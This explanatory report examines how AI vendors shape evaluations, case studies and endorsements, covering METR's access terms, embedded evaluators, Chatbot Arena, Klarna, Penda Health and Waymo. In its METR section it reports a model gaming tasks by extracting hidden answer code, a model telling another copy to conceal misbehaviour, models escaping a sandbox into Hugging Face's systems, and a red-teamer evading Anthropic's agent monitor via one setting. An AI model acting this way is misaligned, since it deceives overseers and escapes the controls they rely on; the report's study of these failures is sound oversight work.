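GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed during METR's two-week evaluation. METR received an early version on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR says it collected the results in its published report after the warning about the bug, except where that report clearly refers to an early version.

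With so little time, METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to its checklist when it concluded that the model posed a low risk. OpenAI stated, among other things, that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. METR published a summary of these answers and said it was assuming they were true and had not verified them.

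The report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test result can be hard to interpret even without a contractual problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

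| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A less careful report could have given only the figure that suited the developer and still been accurate.

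### Tests before release and incidents in use

Most of this evidence comes from tests before release, so it describes what a model can do under test conditions rather than how often it causes harm in use. The GPT-5.6 Sol report also drew on incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its internal use of the model and had shared with METR. In some, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

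METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems. But METR also warned that if later models showed fewer problems, they might just have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator cannot rule that out with an ordinary pre-release test. An evaluator also cannot calculate a rate from a set of incidents without knowing how much use they came from and whether the company shared all of them.

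In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's business is evaluating AI models, so it would gain from the wider access it recommends, but the argument about timing is sound.

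METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Charnock and colleagues report that the visit lasted six days instead of the planned two because OpenAI agreed to further sessions. The investigators still could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigation produced evidence from a real incident, but that evidence concerned OpenAI's internal safeguards more than the products its customers use.

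During an earlier visit to Anthropic, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made Anthropic's software mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitoring no longer covered it. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

### How Anthropic's terms differ

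Companies' terms vary widely. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed AI companies and offered them several descriptions of their evaluators' publication rights. These ranged from evaluators being free to publish without approval once the model was released to the company reviewing the report and publishing it itself.

Anthropic's terms for METR have been closer to the middle. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August, along with extensive other data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought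 that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) also read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and its stated reasons for them.

METR disagreed with how Anthropic had worded one finding, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, the company put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and considered the true figure more likely to be lower than higher, though it said it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less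 than two".

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate, but a reader could not have known how close that estimate was to two, or how unsure Anthropic was about it. METR could point this out only because it had seen the private report and was allowed to discuss it.

Brinsa complains that the public still got METR's verdict without most of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally against relying on evaluators' private judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders need to see the evidence to develop any. An honest evaluator with full access can confirm what a company's records contain, but other researchers cannot find the evaluator's mistakes unless they see those records too.

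### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its own risk assessors, along with desks and company laptops. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both commitments were voluntary, though some laws have begun to require outside audits.

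Anthropic started first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work and would publish its assessments. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

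Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's independence is less clear than METR's, because it also sells services based on Claude under a partnership with Anthropic announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms and to want customers to trust Claude. This conflict of interest does not show that its assessment is biased.

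OpenAI announced its own pilot a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the publication terms of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | That OpenAI had this power, and that its review changed no conclusions |
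| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether METR thinks each redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
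| Transluce's team inside OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

An evaluator can be barred from publishing some of what it learns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one internal model during their six weeks at the company, but may publish results only on released models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. That gives people with authority over OpenAI the chance to act on an unpublished problem, but it doesn't help customers or regulators who see only the public report.

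Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms, so Transluce will be writing about OpenAI while hoping for deeper access. Transluce has promised to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses, which gives readers some protection.

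Apollo Research has a larger team, with six people working at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under Apollo's statement of terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule could stop a careless remark from being reported as a finding, but it could also prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's accurate warning about something that left no written record.

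Goodfire will instead study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still unusual for an independent assessor to study a company that might buy it.

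Critics say the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

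OpenAI has given outsiders more access than they had before, and the evaluators have been unusually open about the limits. But a reader who remembers only Altman's promise could easily give the first reports more weight than these terms justify.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Early access can also distort a comparison when the vendor receives the results privately and chooses which to publish. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask two unnamed AI models the same question and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's score on a leaderboard. Developers can enter unreleased models under temporary names to see how people respond.

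*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that a few large companies had an unfair advantage because they could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops competing models, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

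The advantage could come partly from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. If a company enters only one version, its score will not be inflated on average.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejected the accusation of unfairness. It said any developer could submit models for testing, and one company's decision to submit more did not mean others were treated unfairly. It also argued that a developer that picks its best version is picking a model people really do prefer, and that publishing scores for models the public cannot use made no sense.

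LMArena's argument holds for real differences between versions. If one of Meta's 27 versions was better and Meta released it, users would benefit. But the argument doesn't hold for the part of the score that came from luck, which would shrink as more people voted after the release. Readers could judge how much to allow for luck if the leaderboard showed how many versions each company had tried and how many votes each score was based on. Even a fair score would measure only which answers people prefer, and people may prefer a confident answer that is wrong.

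## Partner case studies and paid endorsements

Many buyers will never read an outside evaluator's report on an AI product. They are more likely to see another customer's account of using it, or a recommendation from someone they follow online. Vendors help produce both. The resulting evidence ranges from very good to nearly worthless, and readers can't judge its quality just from knowing that a partnership exists.

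### How a case study gets made

The vendor's sales or marketing staff usually propose a case study once they know which customers are pleased. Some customers volunteer because they want to look innovative to investors or recruits. Customers may get free usage credits or a discount for taking part, as well as publicity. The vendor typically drafts the text and the customer's communications and legal staff approve it, so each side can remove anything that embarrasses it.

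The contract may settle in advance some of what a customer will do to promote the product. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, has used standard terms that let it name a customer and show its logo in marketing unless the customer opts out by e-mail. Being listed this way shows only that the customer bought the product. Under a reference-customer clause, the customer agrees to do more. For example, a hospital might get 15 per cent off in return for a case study, a press quotation and phone calls with prospective buyers. If the hospital has to promise all this before the system is running, it has agreed to recommend a product it has not yet used.

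Failed deployments seldom become case studies, even when no gag clause applies. The vendor has no reason to publicize a failure, and the customer would have to admit in public that it had wasted money. Readers therefore see mostly successes and rarely know how many customers the vendor left out. Vendors also tend to publish case studies soon after launch, and nobody has to update them if the results get worse.

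### Klarna's customer-service assistant

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced the first month's results of a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25 per cent fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profits by $40 million that year. OpenAI repeats these figures in *Klarna*, a customer story on its website.

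Both companies stood to gain from the story. Klarna had started 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock market listing (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI got a well-known customer with impressive numbers, and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, supplied a quotation praising Klarna that appears in Silicon Canals' *Klarna unveils AI Assistant powered by OpenAI*. The publicity attracted interest from other businesses. The venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in both companies, wrote in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that every company it talked to now wanted "the Klarna customer support thing".

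The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* quotes a passage in which Klarna wrote that "the numbers speak for themselves". Neither that passage nor OpenAI's customer story explains how Klarna calculated the numbers. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of 700 agents. Agents often handle several chats at once, so Klarna may have had a sensible reason for its lower estimate of the work involved, but readers cannot reproduce that estimate.

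A bigger problem with the speed comparison is that the assistant may have taken the easier errands. Suppose two-thirds of errands take anyone 2 minutes and the rest take 29. The average is then 11 minutes, and an assistant that handled only the easy ones would average 2 without being any faster than a person. Repeat inquiries could also have fallen because some customers gave up, not because their problems were solved. None of the figures directly counts wrong answers, such as telling customers they do not owe a payment when they do.

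In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again. He said it had focused too much on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna kept the assistant but wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. The 2024 figures may still have been accurate, since satisfaction could have matched that of human agents in the first month and fallen later, or the average could have hidden poor service on difficult cases. OpenAI's customer story does not mention the change.

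### The first Penda Health study

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model during the visit. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge.

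*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported on the use of an AI decision support tool in 15 Penda clinics. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda.

The study's design was nevertheless far stronger than anything Klarna described. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used it or that the study concerned an AI tool.

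| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. The paper's other figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35 to 29 per cent. The tool seems to have helped, but the raters still found treatment errors in about half of the visits where clinicians had it.

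OpenAI selected the raters, but this is less of a concern because they did not know which group they were judging. They saw only the notes, which is a more serious weakness. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore be better record-keeping. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error.

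The results also depended heavily on Penda's management. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which is compatible with no effect. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers on resolving alerts. The figures in the table come from the seven weeks after that. A clinic that installed the same software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

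Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the follow-up call. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, so what patients do after a visit may partly depend on whether they got the medicine they wanted.

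Penda staff filed 12 safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group, and reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm. One infant in the AI group died after the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the study, when the alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

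OpenAI was open about the disappointing result. Its *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the patient outcomes, discloses the company's financial support and announces a further trial. Korom and colleagues published their analysis code, but privacy rules prevented them from releasing the patient data. Their reporting is detailed enough for readers to catch a small mistake. The headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits in one group's total. The mistake does not affect the error rates.

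### The later randomised trial

The further trial was more independent of OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. Korom and Kiptinness were again among the authors, and both disclosed holding stock options in Penda.

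The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

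The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. If clinics differ in how often treatment fails, the raw comparison partly reflects which clinic patients attended. The adjustment is reasonable, but Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, and readers could not have guessed that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

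The trial could reliably detect an effect only if AI Consult cut treatment failures by at least half. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the first study, which ended four days before the trial began. A large benefit to patients is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a small one.

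The study did confirm that the notes improved. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. This time Penda offered no extra incentives to use it.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their summary that the tool "was safe", but warn later in the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. The reviewers linked no serious harm to the tool among 4,693 patients. By the three-divided-by-*n* rule, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 1,600, even if the reviewers recognised every case in the trial. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 seriously harmed patients.

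### Waymo and Swiss Re

Waymo's partner was Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Employees of the two companies jointly compared liability claims against Waymo's driverless taxis with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises their two studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and the second 25.3 million, in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

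In the second study, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims per mile than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, which is a harder test, and the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. Tesla's comparison with the average American vehicle did not adjust for the age of the cars.

The injury result is based on very few claims. Waymo had two, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. If chance is the only source of error, these counts are compatible with a reduction of about 72 to 99 per cent, and even 72 per cent would be a large improvement.

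Liability claims also measure something narrower than safety. People file them to seek compensation from the party thought to be at fault, so they can miss a crash that a driverless car helped to cause without being legally responsible. Waymo (2024) presented the study as evidence that the company was not responsible for the vast majority of its collisions, which is closer to what claims can show. The claim rate for human drivers is also uncertain, because insurers know how many claims they receive but often have to estimate how far people drive.

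Swiss Re brought knowledge that Waymo lacked, and an insurer that misjudges risk can lose money. But Swiss Re also has an interest in selling insurance for driverless cars, and outsiders cannot inspect either company's claims files. They can still test the broader conclusion with other data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses crash reports that companies must file with the US government. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes a person would typically report to the police. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent.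 The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, though differences in which crashes get reported may explain some of that gap.

Even this check depended on Waymo for the mileage. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers only if it had reported about three times as many miles as its cars had driven. Researchers discarded roughly a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, incidents off public roads or events that were not crashes.

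Some questions can be answered without mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), for example, compares crashes involving automated and human drivers using only public federal data. But outsiders need mileage to tell whether another company's cars crash more often than Waymo's, and they cannot assume that Waymo's record holds for other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo and around 60 for its rival Cruise in public data from early driverless operations in San Francisco.

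### What separated the three accounts

| | Klarna and OpenAI | Penda and OpenAI | Waymo and Swiss Re |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Human agents, with no stated adjustment for difficulty | Clinicians randomly assigned to work without the tool | Human drivers in the same areas, including those with recent cars |
| Failures counted | Repeat inquiries | Errors in notes, patients still unwell, safety reports | Claims for injury and property damage |
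| What outsiders can check | Almost nothing | The analysis code, but not the patient data | Crash reports and Waymo's stated mileage, but not the claims |
| Later evidence | Klarna's chief executive said quality had suffered | A separately funded trial found better notes but no clear benefit to patients | IIHS found fewer crashes per mile |

Vendor staff contributed to all three accounts, so a buyer who rejected everything with vendor involvement would lose two useful studies along with the weak one. The Penda and Waymo studies are more useful because they counted failures as well as successes and used a comparison that could have gone against the vendor. Later work showed how far each result held up. But even a rigorous partnership can be selective. Penda already had strong digital records and an active quality programme, and Waymo chose to publish mileage data that its rivals do not publish.

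### Paid creators

AI companies also pay people to recommend their products. *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) summarises a February 2026 report by the business broadcaster CNBC, which said the two companies were paying some online creators between $400,000 and $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months. The figures are weakly sourced. Aftermath, a website about games and internet culture, points out that CNBC attributed them to one unnamed person familiar with the deals.

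They are also unlikely to be typical. Megan Lieu, a creator who makes business content, said her largest contracts are normally around $30,000. Her biggest sponsorship from an AI company came from Anthropic, though she did not disclose the amount. According to a repost of the news on the cryptocurrency site MEXC, OpenAI and Meta have also invited creators to private events, given them free access to tools, and paid for their travel and hotels. AJ Eckstein, one of the main people describing the boom, runs an agency that arranges such deals for Anthropic and others, so he benefits if companies think everyone else is spending heavily.

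Some creators refuse the money. One told CNBC he could not support something that would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Such refusals make the remaining endorsements less representative of creators' views, even if every creator who accepts is sincere.

### How much sponsorship goes undisclosed

Followers can take a payment into account only if they know about it. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, examined more than 100 million Twitter posts about many brands and estimated that 96 per cent of sponsored posts did not disclose the sponsorship. Their most conservative estimate was 82 per cent. The undisclosed share fell only slightly over time despite stronger enforcement.

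The researchers could not look up who had been paid, so they used a classifier to identify posts that were probably sponsored. This is difficult when most posts are genuine. Suppose a million posts include 1,000 disclosed advertisements and 1,000 undisclosed ones, so the true undisclosed share of advertisements is 50 per cent. If a classifier finds all the undisclosed advertisements but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ordinary posts, it will report nearly 11,000 undisclosed advertisements, and their share will appear to be 92 per cent.

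Ershov and colleagues ran several checks, and their lower estimate of 82 per cent allows for some misclassification. If 96 per cent of advertisements are undisclosed, there are 24 hidden advertisements for every disclosed one, but at 82 per cent there are fewer than five. The study covers one platform and many kinds of brand, so it does not show how often creators hide payments from AI companies. *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, the version published in *Marketing Science*, reports that undisclosed posts tended to be about younger brands. That is a reason to investigate AI companies, many of which are young, but it does not show that the creators they pay also tend to hide the payments.

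### US rules on endorsements

The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a hidden payment as deceptive advertising. Its EndorsementGuides, last revised in 2023, explain how it applies the law. Endorsers must clearly disclose any connection to the company that their audience would not expect and that could affect how much weight the endorsement is given. Such connections include payment, free or discounted products, and early access. A creator who received only a free subscription and a trip to a launch event may have to disclose both, even if the company never asked for a favourable post.

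A company must be able to support what its endorsers claim, just as if it had made the claims itself. If a nurse says in a paid video that an AI triage tool never misses an emergency, the vendor needs evidence that this is true. The nurse's honest belief is not enough, and neither are more testimonials from satisfied nurses. If an advertisement features unusually good results, the company should state what buyers can generally expect. Someone presented as an expert must have the relevant expertise and have used it to examine the product.

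The Guides are not binding, so the FTC has to prove in each case that a practice was deceptive. A separate 2024 rule allows fines for some conduct, including fake reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive.

These rules cover business testimonials as well as social media. Readers may be missing something important if they know that a hospital is a customer but not that it got a discount for praising the product. But the rules do not generally require a vendor to publish its supporting evidence or reveal how many other customers it could have quoted. Disclosure also has limited value by itself, since readers in several experiments did not lower their trust in sponsored claims by the right amount.

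### How testimonials enter safety arguments

Most paid promotion of AI makes no explicit claim about safety. According to Shibu, sponsored posts usually show how a product fits into someone's work. Fortune (2025) describes Microsoft videos in which the creator Brandon Edelman asks the Copilot assistant about dating, trip planning and imposter syndrome. Such videos are very weak evidence of safety, and few people would cite them for that purpose.

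Paid endorsements can imply that a system is reliable. In one video, Edelman asks whether he would still have to pay his credit card bills if he died, and Copilot answers, "Yes, debts don't disappear." This is roughly right, because the debts usually become a claim on the dead person's estate, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that relatives have to pay them. The video presents Copilot as a dependable source on a legal question but gives no evidence of how often it gets such questions wrong.

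Testimony from professional customers enters safety arguments more directly. When OpenAI (2026) launched its healthcare products in January, it named eight hospital organisations that were already adopting them. It also quoted an executive at Boston Children's Hospital, who said earlier work with a custom OpenAI system had let the hospital "prove value in a secure environment". The quotation includes no measurements. On the same page, OpenAI cited the first Penda study as early evidence that AI can improve care with appropriate safeguards and clinician oversight.

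That is a fair description of what the study suggested, but it appeared in support of different products. Those products used GPT-5.2, while Penda had used GPT-4o in a tool designed around Kenyan guidelines and its own clinics. The newer model is probably better, but the study did not test it or the way an American hospital would supervise it. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, soon dropped the distinction, listing the Penda result under "Benchmark Breakthroughs" in its account of GPT-5.2.

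OpenAI's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (August 2026), a profile of one of the study's authors, repeats the 16 and 13 per cent reductions in errors. It does not mention that the randomised trial, which *Nature Medicine* had already published, was designed to measure the benefit to patients and found no clear benefit.

A sincere testimonial can have the same effect. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. Her account is good evidence that the tool can catch a dangerous oversight. It does not conflict with the trial, which could easily have missed a benefit that few patients receive.

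But one success does not show how often the tool gives bad advice or whether clinicians notice when it does. In the trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A safety argument that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's mistakes would need to show how clinicians responded to such alerts.

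## Rules that separate payment from findings

Medicine and health software have rules against several of the distortions described so far. Most of these rules still let the company pay for the evidence but restrict what it can do in return. In 2026, three American states passed laws on outside evaluation of AI, and these mostly take the same approach. Some researchers want to go further and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

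### Studies that promote the product

Since 2012, European law has barred companies from running a safety study of a drug already on sale if conducting the study promotes the drug's use. The ban covers studies that observe ordinary treatment, like the German ones that Spelsberg and colleagues examined. Companies may pay participating doctors only for their time and expenses. If a regulator orders the study, the company must submit its plan before starting, and the regulator can reject a plan that is promotional or badly designed.

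The rule mainly limits the choice of sites and users, since a company may no longer recruit doctors for their sales value. Regulators judge a study by what it does rather than why the company wanted it, so they do not need internal e-mails like Merck's. But the rule is hard to apply strictly, because a literal reading could ban many useful studies. The results from Koch and colleagues suggest that taking part can lead doctors to prescribe more even when a study shows few signs of a marketing purpose.

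The payment limit is also open to interpretation. Before the rules, the German median was €200 per patient, which would be fair for two hours' work at €100 an hour but generous for filling in a ten-minute form. There is little evidence that the rules changed companies' behaviour. The German notifications show what companies did beforehand, and a proper test would need similar notifications from later years.

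### Registration of studies

Registration limits sponsors' control over what a trial measures and whether it is published. The register lists a trial's planned outcomes in advance, so others can notice if the trial is never published or its outcomes change. Leading journals introduced a registration requirement in 2005, and a US law of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results, usually within a year of finishing.

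In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin published some of the best evidence for making researchers register their main outcome in advance. They examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when registration was required. Other research practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. The result also suggests that even researchers with no product to sell may pick flattering outcomes if nobody can check.

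Registration works only if someone compares the register with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading journals and reported in 2019 that 58 had undeclared changes to their outcomes. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results for only 64 per cent of the trials whose results were due under the US law, and on time for only 41 per cent. Companies did better than universities. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined any.

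Vendors of AI products outside medicine generally have no duty to register pilots, so a buyer who sees one successful pilot has no register to check for failed ones.

### Journal rules on sponsors

Journals have also tried to limit sponsors' control over data and text. In 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would require authors to describe the sponsor's role and would refuse studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication.

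*Annals of Internal Medicine* was one of those journals, yet two years later it published Merck's ADVANTAGE trial, whose lead author said he had no role in the data. Editors depend on what authors tell them, and contracts are usually private. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues obtained the protocols of 44 industry trials from the mid-1990s and found that in half of them the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these constraints.

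Authors now disclose more, but sponsors still do much of the research. In 2018, Kristine Rasmussen and colleagues examined 200 industry-funded trials in leading journals. The sponsor had helped to analyse the data in 73 per cent of them, and an academic author had done so in only 40 per cent. Readers can at least see the sponsor's role now. AI vendors can avoid journal rules altogether by publishing case studies on their own websites.

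### The US register of payments to doctors

Since 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report most payments and gifts to American doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes them on its Open Payments website. The register reveals conflicts of interest but doesn't restrict them. Few patients look at it, so its main users may be researchers and journalists. In a national survey that Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues published in 2017, 65 per cent of adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year had seen one who took industry payments. Only 5 per cent of respondents knew whether their own doctor took them. The register was new when the survey took place, so awareness may have grown since.

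The register covers an AI company only if it makes a drug, device or medical supply of the kinds the law lists. A company that sells hospitals a general chatbot or record-keeping software would not normally have to report what it pays those hospitals.

### The ban on gag clauses in health software

Gag clauses used to be common in contracts for electronic health records. In 2015, *Politico* obtained 11 of these contracts from American hospitals and health systems and found that all but one could keep large amounts of information about the software from the public. The following year, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. It bars developers of government-certified health software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security or their experience of using it, including safety problems.

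Rules issued in 2020 allow developers some exceptions. They may still:

- restrict what their own employees and contractors say;
- keep confidential the parts of the software that users do not see;
- protect their intellectual property and set some limits on sharing screenshots;
- keep the results of testing before release confidential until the product is on the market.

None of these exceptions allows a developer to stop a user from reporting a hazard to a government agency or a patient safety organisation. The last exception also expires on release, whereas the OpenAI terms could keep results from an early version confidential after the final version came out.

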